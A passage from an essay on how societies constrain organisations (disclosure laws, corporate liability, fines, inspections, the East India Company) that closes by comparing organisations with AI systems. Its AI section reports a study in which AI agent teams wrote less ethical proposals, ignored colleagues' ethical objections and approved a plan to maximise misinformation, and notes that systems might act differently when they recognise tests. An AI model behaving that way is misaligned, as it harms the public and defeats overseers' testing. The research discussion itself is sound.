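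Secrecy also protects wrongdoing, and incompetent or corrupt experts can claim that outsiders would not understand their work. Nguyen accepts that openness roots out corruption, but thinks it does so at the expense of expert judgment. How much judgment is lost varies a good deal with what an organisation has to disclose. The parents at Bristol could have understood that too many babies were dying, even though they could not have judged a surgeon's technique. Publishing death rates would not have required the surgeons to explain their decisions.

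Publishing results can also distort decisions. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and colleagues, found that surgeons and hospitals then favoured healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. Prat's fund manager could not choose easier cases in this way, because every manager in the model faces the same kind of choice. Publishing results works best when the people being judged cannot choose the easy cases, or when somebody can reliably adjust the figures for the hard ones.

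### Do information laws empty the archives?

Officials may also respond to disclosure rules by writing less down. Critics in Sweden, which has had a law on access to official documents since 1766, have complained of "empty archives". Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's Freedom of Information Act in 2000, later called himself a "nincompoop" for passing it, partly because he thought the Act discouraged frank discussion.

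*The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), by Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover, found little evidence of this effect, relying largely on interviews with officials. Officials need records to do their jobs, and many thought that having no record of a decision would get them into more trouble than having to release one. Where record-keeping had declined, there were other explanations, such as email and ministers' preference for informal meetings.

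It is hard to be sure whether disclosure laws make officials write less down, because nobody can count the memos they decided not to write, and they have little reason to admit to avoiding the law. Researchers could study the Fed only because it had secretly kept a record of how people talked in private, which Whitehall had not done.

Later evidence gives Blair's complaint more support, at least for informal messages. In 2020 a senior Scottish civil servant reminded colleagues in a WhatsApp group that the public could request their messages, and pointed them to the button for clearing the chat. After this came out at the UK's Covid-19 inquiry in 2024, the Scottish Government decided to stop using such apps for official business by spring 2025. In March 2025, senior American officials discussed imminent air strikes on Yemen in a group on the messaging app Signal, with some messages set to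 delete automatically. The public found out because one official had added a journalist by mistake.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because officials may still keep formal files, as Hazell and colleagues found, while deleting the chats in which they worked out what to put in them. Those chats are often the best evidence of their reasons. But people used to have many of these conversations by telephone or in corridors, which left no record, so the archives may not be much emptier than before.

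A right to see documents does little if no one created them, but a duty to create them might help. New Zealand's Public Records Act of 2005 requires public offices to create and keep full and accurate records of their affairs. An official can still comply by writing down a respectable reason after the decision, and a reader of the file may be unable to tell that the reason came later.

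## How have people constrained organisations they cannot see into, and has it worked?

Courts could seldom punish companies if they had to establish why a company actually acted, because its files may contain only a respectable reason that somebody added later. Lawyers have dealt with this by deciding in advance whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. Other controls, such as licences and insurance, can work without anyone knowing the company's reasons. Railton credits "countervailing institutions and normative practices" with a fair amount of progress, and he is right about some of them. Safety inspections, for example, have measurably reduced injuries, but the evidence that punishment alone deters companies is weak.

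### Whose guilt counts as the company's?

In 1904 the New York Central railway's published price for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Two of its traffic managers secretly agreed to pay back 5 cents so that a Detroit sugar dealer would not ship by water. Federal law required railways to charge everyone the published price. The company argued that it could not be guilty because neither its board nor its shareholders had authorised a crime.

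In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court rejected this argument and upheld a fine of $108,000 against the company. The assistant traffic manager had to pay $6,000. The judges reasoned that the company had given its managers the power to set prices and so had to answer for how they used it. They added that the laws against rebates had not worked when only individuals faced punishment, because it was the companies that profited. American federal courts still apply a similar rule. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work at least partly for its benefit, even if the employee disobeyed its instructions.

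English judges took a much narrower view. In September 1969 a pensioner called Coane went to a Tesco supermarket in Northwich for washing powder that a poster offered at 2s. 11d. When the cheap packs ran out, an assistant had put out full-price ones without telling the manager. The manager had not checked the shelf, but wrote "All special offers O.K." in his daily record. Coane had to pay 3s. 11d., and magistrates fined Tesco £25.

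In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), Tesco won in the House of Lords using a defence for businesses that had taken all reasonable care and could show that someone else was at fault. Lord Reid said that the people who direct a company, normally its board and most senior managers, act as the company, while everyone else works for it. The manager at fault ran one of several hundred shops, so his carelessness did not legally count as Tesco's. An MP soon complained in Parliament that nobody had expected a large firm to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971).

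The result was fair to Tesco, which had trained the manager and sent an inspector to his shop every week. But courts applied the same principle to much more serious crimes, and prosecutors in the ferry case could not convict the company because they could not find a director who was personally guilty.

The rule in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) goes further than the one in the railway case, because it let a jury add together what the bank's employees knew. The First Circuit upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts of wilfully breaking the reporting law. The customer and the two head tellers charged with helping to hide his withdrawals were the only human defendants, and the jury had acquitted them all.

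The case is weaker support than it seems for convicting a company when each employee knew only a harmless fragment. The trial judge let the jury add up the employees' knowledge, but not their intentions. To convict, the jury had to find either that some employee had deliberately broken the law or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to it. The judge told jurors to consider how the bank trained its staff, checked their work and responded to warnings. There was also evidence that one head teller knew the rule and once ignored it for a man because he was "a good customer".

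Under Britain's *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior management's part must be a substantial element of the breach, but no individual has to be guilty. The Act covers police forces and government departments as well as companies. *About corporate manslaughter*, from the workplace safety regulator HSE, notes that the Act exempts public policy decisions and core public functions.

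At the water company whose staff made three separately harmless changes, no employee committed a crime, so neither the American rule for employees nor the *Tesco* rule would make the company guilty. Adding up the staff's knowledge would establish that the company knew about all three changes, but not that it meant harm. The 2007 Act could apply if someone died, because senior managers should have had a procedure for checking whether the changes were safe together.

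Prosecutors have rarely used the Act. Hazards, a workplace safety campaign magazine, reports that supporters had expected about 45 cases a year. A count released in June 2024 listed 43 concluded cases since 2011. Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases*, which covers the years to April 2017, found that all but one of the companies prosecuted were small or medium-sized. Senior managers are easier to connect to a death when they work on the same site. Convictions still happen occasionally. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) cites recent guilty pleas by UK Athletics and by a nursery where a 14-month-old child died.

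### British law since 2023

Parliament has largely replaced the *Tesco* rule. Since December 2023, a company has been criminally liable for fraud, bribery and many other economic crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to all offences from 29 June 2026.

A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests this could include regional managers and division heads. The definition probably still would not include the manager of one Tesco shop.

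Separate offences cover what junior staff and outside agents do. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* explains that a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery or the facilitation of tax evasion, and that a large organisation can also be guilty of failing to prevent fraud. A company has a defence if its procedures for preventing the crime were reasonable or, for bribery, adequate. The defence gives companies a reason to examine their own workings, which they can do much more easily than a prosecutor can.

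Section 250 provides no such defence. Unlike American law, it also doesn't require the manager to have been trying to benefit the company. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) points out that a company could be liable even when it is the victim. If a finance director stole from her employer, for example, the employer might be guilty of fraud against itself. Prosecutors would be unlikely to bring that case, but the company would be relying on their discretion.

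The wider rule may not lead to many trials. Slaughter and May noted in May 2026 that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the 2023 version. Prosecutors also cannot settle most of the newly covered offences through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a company pays a penalty and promises to reform, and prosecutors eventually drop the charge.

### When the wrongdoer is a state

International law also needs rules of attribution, because only people can fire guns or sign deportation orders. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when a state is responsible for wrongdoing. Any official's acts count as the state's, even if the official is junior or disobeyed orders. The acts of private people generally count only if the state instructed, directed or controlled them, or later adopted what they did as its own.

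The rule about officials is older than the articles. In 1914 two Mexican officers demanded money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman living in Mexico, and shot him when he did not pay. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the men had used their position as officers to seize him, even though nobody thought the government had wanted him dead.

States can avoid this rule by supporting armed groups that are not officially theirs. In 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. Belgrade had supported these forces for years. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the genocide was not Serbia's own act, because there was too little proof that Serbia had directed or effectively controlled the killings. But it found that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent them. The British offences of failing to prevent a crime rest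 on similar reasoning, as they also apply when an organisation had influence over the wrongdoer but did not commit the crime.

Finding a state responsible may achieve little, because no police force can make it pay. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government.

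### Does punishment deter companies?

The railway case shows how a fine is supposed to work. One of the six counts concerned shipments on which the company repaid $1,524.99. At 5 cents per 100 pounds, that is about 3 million pounds of sugar, and the railway kept roughly $5,490 after the repayment. The fine for that count was $18,000. Even if carrying the sugar had cost nothing, the deal would have lost the railway money on average if the chance of punishment was more than about 31 per cent.

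But the chance of detection is often lower. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds by large American companies come to light. They used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which forced its other clients to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to look hard for anything Andersen had missed, so the frauds that emerged among its former clients gave some idea of how many stay hidden elsewhere.

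In *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a review of the research, the criminologist Sally Simpson and her colleagues found no consistent evidence that punishment alone reduces corporate offending. Combinations of measures, such as inspections backed by penalties, had better results. Much of the research was weak, partly because it is hard to count offences nobody has discovered. A regulator that looks harder will find more violations even if companies are behaving better.

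Injuries are easier to count than hidden offences. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in high-risk industries for inspection at random, which allowed David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson to make a fair comparison. They reported in 2012 that inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injury claims than similar uninspected ones, and 26 per cent lower injury costs. They found no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Inspectors could see an unguarded saw and order the company to put a guard on it without finding out why it had been left unguarded.

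Publicising a penalty can extend its effect beyond the organisation penalised. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied the US safety regulator's practice of issuing a press release whenever a penalty exceeded a certain amount. After a press release, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. He estimated that achieving the same improvement through inspections alone would have taken 210 extra inspections.

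The record on large companies is less encouraging. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that between 10 and 20 per cent of significant corporate criminal settlements with the US Justice Department involved companies that had settled with it before. This suggests that some companies can afford to settle repeatedly, but it does not prove that the earlier penalties failed. A bank with 200,000 employees has many more opportunities to offend than a small firm, and the second offence may have happened in a different country or department.

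The Boeing case shows how far prosecutors will go to avoid convicting an important company. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived regulators about software on the 737 Max that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. Prosecutors agreed to drop a criminal charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance. Days before the three years were up, a panel blew off one of its aircraft in flight, and the Justice Department later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 prosecutors made a new deal that did not require a guilty plea, and the judge dismissed the case, though he made clear that he disagreed with the prosecutors' decision.

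American policy has since become more lenient towards companies that come forward. In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division promised not to prosecute companies that report their own crimes, cooperate fully and correct the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. This could reveal crimes prosecutors would never have found. But the promise will work only if companies expect worse treatment for keeping quiet, and President Trump had ordered a pause that February in enforcement of the law against bribing foreign officials. Enforcement resumed in June under narrower guidelines.

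### Who pays the fine?

The railway's lawyers argued in 1908 that fining a company punishes its innocent shareholders without giving them a hearing. Lord Morris, a judge in the *Tesco* case, had a similar concern. Solicitors Journal's *Corporate crime and the senior manager test* quotes him: "We do not punish people in criminal courts for the misdeeds of others."

Shareholders have a weak complaint if the fine only takes back the profit from the crime, because they were never entitled to that profit. They also accept that they will lose money when managers make bad decisions. Their complaint is stronger when the fine exceeds the profit, as it must to deter companies that usually escape detection. By the time the company is fined, some of the shareholders who profited may have sold their shares to people who knew nothing about the crime.

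Large fines can also hurt employees, customers and creditors, and still be too small to deter crime. The American law professor John Coffee called this the "deterrence trap" in 1981. Suppose a company can make £10 million from a crime and has a one in ten chance of being caught. A fine must exceed £100 million to make the crime unprofitable on average. If the company has only £30 million, it cannot pay a fine that large, but a fine of £30 million would still put everyone out of work.

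Prosecutors often cite Arthur Andersen as a warning against convicting companies. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. But Andersen was unusually vulnerable, because an auditor depends almost entirely on its reputation and needs permission to audit public companies. The lawyer Gabriel Markoff examined publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Prosecutors may have spared the companies most likely to collapse, but that risk does not justify sparing every company.

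Fining a public body is harder to defend than fining a company. In 2018 a judge fined Southern Health, an NHS trust, £2 million over the deaths of two patients. The trust had no shareholders who had profited from its failings, and the money came from a budget meant for patients. A court order to change how the trust looked after patients would have been more useful, although the fine did publicly mark how serious the failings were.

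The objection applies to punishment, not to debts or compensation. The obvious answer to it is to punish guilty individuals wherever possible, and the Crown Prosecution Service tells its prosecutors that charging a company should not be a substitute for charging the individuals responsible.

### Limits that work from outside

Strict liability makes an organisation pay for certain kinds of harm even if it was not careless. If a reservoir company must pay for any flood its dam causes, a court does not have to find out who ignored a crack in the dam. The company has a reason to look for cracks, as long as it has enough money to pay for the damage. A company with few assets can take a large risk and leave victims uncompensated, so governments often also require insurance.

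Insurers can also make their customers safer. In the 1830s Zachariah Allen, a textile manufacturer in Rhode Island, asked for a lower premium because he had protected his mill against fire. His insurer refused, so he and other mill owners founded a mutual insurance company, which accepted well-protected mills and inspected them regularly. An insurer needs to know how often mills with sprinklers burn down, but it can set a premium without knowing how their owners make decisions. This works less well for new or very rare disasters, because the insurer has no reliable figures to base a premium on.

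Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company, which must satisfy the regulator that it is fit to operate, whereas a prosecutor must prove that a company has committed an offence. In 2017 London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence, partly because of how the company reported serious crimes. Uber admitted mistakes, changed its practices and won a 15-month licence in court. The authority refused again in 2019, after finding that unauthorised drivers had made at least 14,000 trips using other drivers' accounts, and Uber again won a limited licence in court. Uber changed its practices under the threat of closure, but that threat becomes harder to carry out as more people depend on the company.

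Competition lets customers punish a company by leaving, without having to understand it. A bakery that sells stale bread will lose business no matter why the bread is stale. But customers must be able to judge what they are buying, and a family choosing a nursing home may not discover that it is understaffed until much later. Competition can also encourage wrongdoing. The New York Central railroad broke the law because it was afraid of losing sugar shipments to boats.

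Governments rarely have competitors in that sense, so constitutions divide their powers among bodies that can obstruct one another. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so. The judges had to decide only whether the Constitution or Congress had given him that power, so they did not need to know whether he was motivated by the war, the unions or the next election. Truman thought the decision was wrong, but he returned the mills at once.

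### People who refuse and people who tell

The Supreme Court had no soldiers to enforce its ruling on the steel mills. The ruling worked because Truman and his officials were willing to obey it, so even a limit imposed from outside an organisation may depend on the people inside it.

People inside an organisation can also refuse improper orders. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left office. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox. Refusing an order may only pass the work to someone else, as it did here. But the refusals showed the public that something was badly wrong, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, whose work helped to end his presidency.

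Refusal works best where an organisation needs many willing people, or a few who are hard to replace. It also depends on their judgment, because conscience can lead a clerk to refuse to process a lawful benefit claim when he disapproves of the claimant.

Whistleblowers can supply information that outsiders would otherwise lack. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17 per cent of them to light, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. Among the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

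Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of the money it recovers. This matters most in health care, because the government pays for so much of it. In one study, employees exposed 41 per cent of the health care frauds but only 14 per cent of those in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

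### The East India Company

Most of these controls were missing or ineffective when the East India Company became a government. Elizabeth I had given a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. The company hired soldiers to guard its trading posts and then used its army to take sides in Indian wars. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal, one of the richest regions in the world. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes there.

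The East India Company's directors in London could see very little of what their employees in India were doing. A letter often took six months to reach Calcutta, and the reply took another six. The employees traded for their own profit and accepted enormous presents from Indian princes. British ministers had some reason to leave the arrangement alone, because in 1767 the company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year.

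The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and famine followed. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal in 1772, estimated that a third of the population had died, which would be about ten million people. Some historians think the number was much lower. The company did not cause the drought, but it gave little relief and went on demanding taxes. Hastings reported that it collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine.

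Reports of the famine and of the employees' fortunes caused outrage in Britain, but Parliament had little leverage over the East India Company until 1772, when the company could not pay its debts and asked the government for help. The government lent it £1.4 million, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act of 1773. The Act banned employees from taking presents, created a supreme court in Calcutta and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about government and war. It also put Bengal under a governor-general, Warren Hastings, and a council of four, who could outvote him. Three of the four opposed Hastings on almost everything.

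William Pitt's India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy councillors, which could read the East India Company's papers and change its orders on war, taxation and government. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. The Act declared that conquest in India was against the wish and honour of the British nation, but the board was months away from India. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, conquered Mysore and fought the Marathas, often before London could respond. By 1803 the company had an army of about 200,000, most of them Indians, which the historian William Dalrymple puts at twice the size of Britain's own.

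Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and in 1833 stopped it from trading at all, which left governing as its only business. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the revolt spread across northern India. After a brutal war, the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown, 93 years after the company had begun to tax Bengal.

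The shareholders did well out of these reforms. The 1833 settlement guaranteed them 10.5 per cent a year from Indian taxes, which they received until 1874, when the government bought them out at twice the face value of their stock. Famines continued under the Crown. More than five million people died in the famine of 1876 to 1878, while India kept exporting grain. Parliament had made India's rulers accountable to it, but Indians had no vote in parliamentary elections.

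## Which features do AI systems share with organisations, and which do they lack?

People developed factory inspections, corporate fines and constitutions to control organisations made up of other people. How well such methods would work on AI systems depends partly on what those systems share with organisations. List thinks they share a good deal. In his view, agency can run on at least three kinds of "hardware": biological in people and animals, electronic in robots and other AI systems, and social in organisations. One delivery firm might plan its routes through dispatchers, forms and morning meetings, and another with a computer program. Both arrangements keep track of where the vans are, aim to deliver parcels on time, and send out drivers accordingly. List even suggests that an organisation is a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on what Rohit Parikh called "social software".

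Organisations and AI systems also show similar evidence of agency. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that something counts as an agent if people can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it has beliefs and goals. Investors predict what companies will do in this way, as chess players do with chess programs. List regards successful prediction as good evidence of agency, but he thinks being an agent means actually having states that represent the world and states that motivate action.

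In his 2021 comparison, List wrote that human-like AI was "still elusive". His examples of existing systems included driverless cars, drones and robots that could assemble flat-pack furniture. By late 2026, AI systems could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. List had said only that an AI system might one day be conversable, Pettit's word for being open to challenge by reasons. Someone who tells a chatbot today that its refusal is unreasonable will usually get a reasoned reply, and sometimes a different answer, though the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the answer.

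AI systems, like organisations, can leave responsibility gaps. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system misses a tumour, although its makers tested it properly, the regulator approved it and the doctors used it as instructed. Perhaps nobody was careless. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that it is wrong to hold manufacturers responsible for learning machines whose behaviour they cannot predict. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anybody. He is probably right, because a company can test an unpredictable product for longer or decide not to sell it. But List expects some gaps to remain even when everyone takes proper care, so he would license AI for high-stakes work only if the system or its legal representative is fit to answer for what it does.

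List also points out that people constitute an organisation but only cause an AI system. When Pettit's worker-owned company orders a safety guard, the order consists of things that its owners and staff do. List and Pettit needed a theorem to show that the company's view could still differ from its members' views, but an AI system needs no such theorem because its decisions do not consist of anyone's votes. Its designers influence it from outside, and List compares them to parents, who shape their children but do not normally answer for what those children do as adults.

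Comparing developers to parents understates developers' responsibility. An AI company can retrain its system or withdraw it from use, whereas parents cannot rewrite their adult daughter's values. As long as the company keeps that power, it is better placed than a parent to prevent the next mistake.

### How people blame a person, a company and a robot

The parallels philosophers see between companies and machines may not affect how other people judge them. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested this with a story about a farm. Jarvis manages the potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Different participants read that Jarvis was an employee, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and in its outcome.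 Either a dry season made the pollution severe and many local people suffered serious health problems, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

Each of the 513 participants, all in the United States, read one of 12 versions of the story and rated from 1 to 7 how wrong Jarvis's action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

Participants' moral judgements depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. After allowing for the other factors, knowledge accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in ratings of wrongness and 22 per cent of the variation in blame, while the type of agent accounted for only 0.1 per cent and 3.8 per cent. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human employee. They were also about equally willing to say that each kind of Jarvis "knew" about the pollution, even when they could choose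 the more cautious "had information" about it.

The one exception was that when people came to harm, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also seemed to blame the robot less when it had caused harm than when the rain had prevented any. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people who hear about a serious injury look for a human who is really responsible. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Each version had only about 43 participants, and the difference in blame between the harmful and harmless outcomes was barely significant when the robot knew about the danger and not significant when it did not.

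The finding that people blame a robot less than a company for the same harm is firmer and could matter in practice. Companies fear bad publicity partly because the public holds the company itself responsible. If an AI system harms people, the public may blame the company that made or used it rather than the system. That would put pressure on somebody who can pay compensation and change the system.

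### When AI systems form an organisation

Developers also combine AI systems into teams, which resemble organisations more closely than a single system does. Companies already use such teams for research, programming, data analysis and customer service. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI organization" for a team of AI agents that have different roles, communicate with one another and work towards a common goal. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, asked whether a team would behave as ethically as a single agent running the same model.

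The researchers set 12 tasks in which unethical choices could help a business. In ten of them, the AI acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. They based these ten tasks on conduct that had led US federal agencies to take action against real organisations. One client was a regional bank that wanted to expand and increase its profits. Countrywide Financial had pursued the same aims with lending practices that led to a $335 million discrimination settlement in 2011. In each team, agents with jobs such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine the discussion.

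The remaining two tasks involved writing software. One program had to choose the 50 news articles that would get the most views, from a collection where false stories tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. An AI grader scored the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7 on principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its models, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Single agents refused to write the proposal more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without refusals. Human raters who did not know which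 proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical, though by a smaller margin. These raters were ordinary online workers, so the difference was visible to the public, but experts in ethics might judge its size differently.

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out what had gone wrong, and found that dividing up the work was part of the problem. A manager agent split each job into smaller ones, and any concern it left out of the instructions for a smaller job tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical objections, while agents told to search the web or project the finances did so without objecting. On the news task, single agents in 30 of 50 runs added fixed safeguards to their programs, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams in 37 of 50 runs relied entirely on a language model's predictions.

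Agents that noticed a problem did not change what the team did. In the consultancies, agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a way to maximise misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced program itself, but it approved the plan without mentioning that the two conflicted.

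Official inquiries found similar failures in human organisations. Legal advice about Robodebt stayed in one department, and the bosun of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* thought that closing the doors was somebody else's job. The AI agents had no careers to protect, so their failures suggest that the division of labour can make an organisation behave worse even without the laziness or fear for one's career that might be blamed in human staff. The evidence is not conclusive, because language models may have learned the habits of human offices from human writing.

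The experiment also rules out the explanation that the organisation hired the wrong people, which is always possible for a real company. Every agent in a team ran the same model as the single agent that behaved better. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an organisation can act differently from how its members would act alone, without relying on an invented vote about a pay rise.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, nearly closed the gap on some tasks. Here both scores run from 0 to 1:

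| | Teams' lead on business, Opus 4.1 | Teams' lead on business, Opus 4.5 | Teams' shortfall on ethics, Opus 4.1 | Teams' shortfall on ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.550 | 0.062 | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.087 | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, single agents and teams both behaved more ethically with the newer model, but they improved by the same amount, so teams were still less ethical than single agents by the same margin. Training individual agents better can therefore greatly improve a team, but a developer cannot assume that it will.

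The gap was not consistent in OpenAI's models either. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. Teams of GPT-5-mini were often worse at business than single agents, partly because the agents failed to send emails in the right format. When the researchers graded these models against OpenAI's published rules, they found a difference between teams and single agents in only some scenarios. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the size of the gap in 2025 is weak evidence about AI teams today. The gap is still a good reason to test a team as a whole, even if each agent in it has passed its own tests.

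The researchers tried 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with and without hierarchies, and found that structure had only small effects. Adding a review stage was not enough to close the gap. The proportion of agents instructed to ignore ethics did matter, much as one would expect in a human firm.

### Copying, merging and speed

The reviewers in these teams ran the same model as the agents whose work they checked, a weakness that human reviewers usually lack. Suppose a bank has three clerks examine every large payment, and each clerk misses one fraud in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one fraud in a thousand. If the bank replaces them with three copies of an AI system that share the same blind spot, all three could miss as many as one fraud in ten.

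Organisations can also reproduce, and Runciman thinks this explains much of their success. But a supermarket chain that opens a new shop has to hire and train new people, who will not all behave like the staff of the old one. A developer can copy an AI system exactly and run thousands of copies at once, which makes AI systems harder to punish. When a court closes a company, the staff find other jobs and the company's routines mostly disappear. Deleting one copy of an AI system achieves little if the others keep running. The court would also first need a way to tell AI agents apart, a problem that *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses.

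Developers can merge AI systems too, for example by averaging the parameters of two versions of the same model. When one organisation absorbs another, it normally takes on the other's debts, as the Dutch water board's successor did. There is no settled rule about what a merged AI system should inherit.

Copying gives anyone trying to control AI one large advantage, because they can test the same situation many times. Shen and colleagues could run the same software task 50 times and count how often a team left out the safeguards. Nobody can rerun the Australian government's 2015 decision on Robodebt to find out how often it would approve the scheme. A regulator could test copies of an AI system in thousands of simulated emergencies before anyone relied on it. The results would be misleading if the system recognised the tests and behaved differently in real use.

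AI systems also act much faster than organisations run by people. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) mentions that a trading algorithm can wipe a trillion dollars off the markets in minutes. By contrast, the corruption findings about Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme took eleven years. A court can order compensation long after the event, but it cannot stop an action that is over before anyone complains.

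The East India Company's directors had to wait about a year for a reply from Calcutta. The owner of an AI system can reach it instantly, but the system may make thousands of decisions before the owner reads a report on the first. Faster communication therefore helps only if something can act on the information quickly enough. Stock exchanges partly solve this problem by halting trading automatically when prices move too far. The halt is an external control, like an insurance premium or a licence, so the exchange does not need to know why prices are falling. It is harder to design an automatic halt for a system that writes legal advice, because bad advice does not show up as a sudden change in a number.

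### What an organisation gets from its human members

Chesterman thinks the analogy between companies and AI systems fails in crucial respects. He argues that companies consist of people, so one can ultimately trace their decisions to human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI system is an artefact whose actions may be opaque even to its creators. He makes companies sound easier to understand than they are, because sometimes there is probably no decision to trace, as at the ferry company.

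But Mr Justice Sheen could still question the company's human members and suspend two officers' certificates. Members can also act before an inquiry begins, as whistleblowers do, and as Elliot Richardson did when he refused to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor.

AI agents can also refuse, since developers train them to turn down harmful requests. In Shen and colleagues' consultancies, though, a refusal had little effect because the other agents stopped emailing the one that had refused and carried on without it. The client was still likely to receive a finished proposal. Richardson's refusal did not save the prosecutor's job either, because Robert Bork later carried out the order, but Richardson was able to resign in public.

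An AI system's refusals are also easier to remove than a workforce's. A government that wants 10,000 clerks to apply an unjust rule has to persuade, frighten or replace many of them, and some will talk to journalists. If 10,000 copies of one AI system do the work, the government may only need to have the system retrained once. But a developer who trains the system well could make all the copies refuse together, which clerks seldom manage. Control over an AI system therefore depends on who trains it much more than control over an organisation depends on who trains its staff.

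Human members bring feelings to an organisation too. Kuipers hoped that companies without a conscience could draw on the moral sense of their staff, but an AI system has no staff. List thinks that AI systems, unlike companies, might conceivably become conscious if engineers made their information processing as integrated as that of a mammal's brain, though he called this very hypothetical. If AI systems keep their commitments reliably without feeling anything, they will be better evidence than any company for Railton's claim that norms do not strictly require emotion.

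### If organisations no longer need people

AI may also change organisations by doing the work of their members. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served people's interests largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need soldiers, officials and taxpayers. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in one role after another, organisations will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less power to insist on it. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anybody planning it. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that Western states had treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us".

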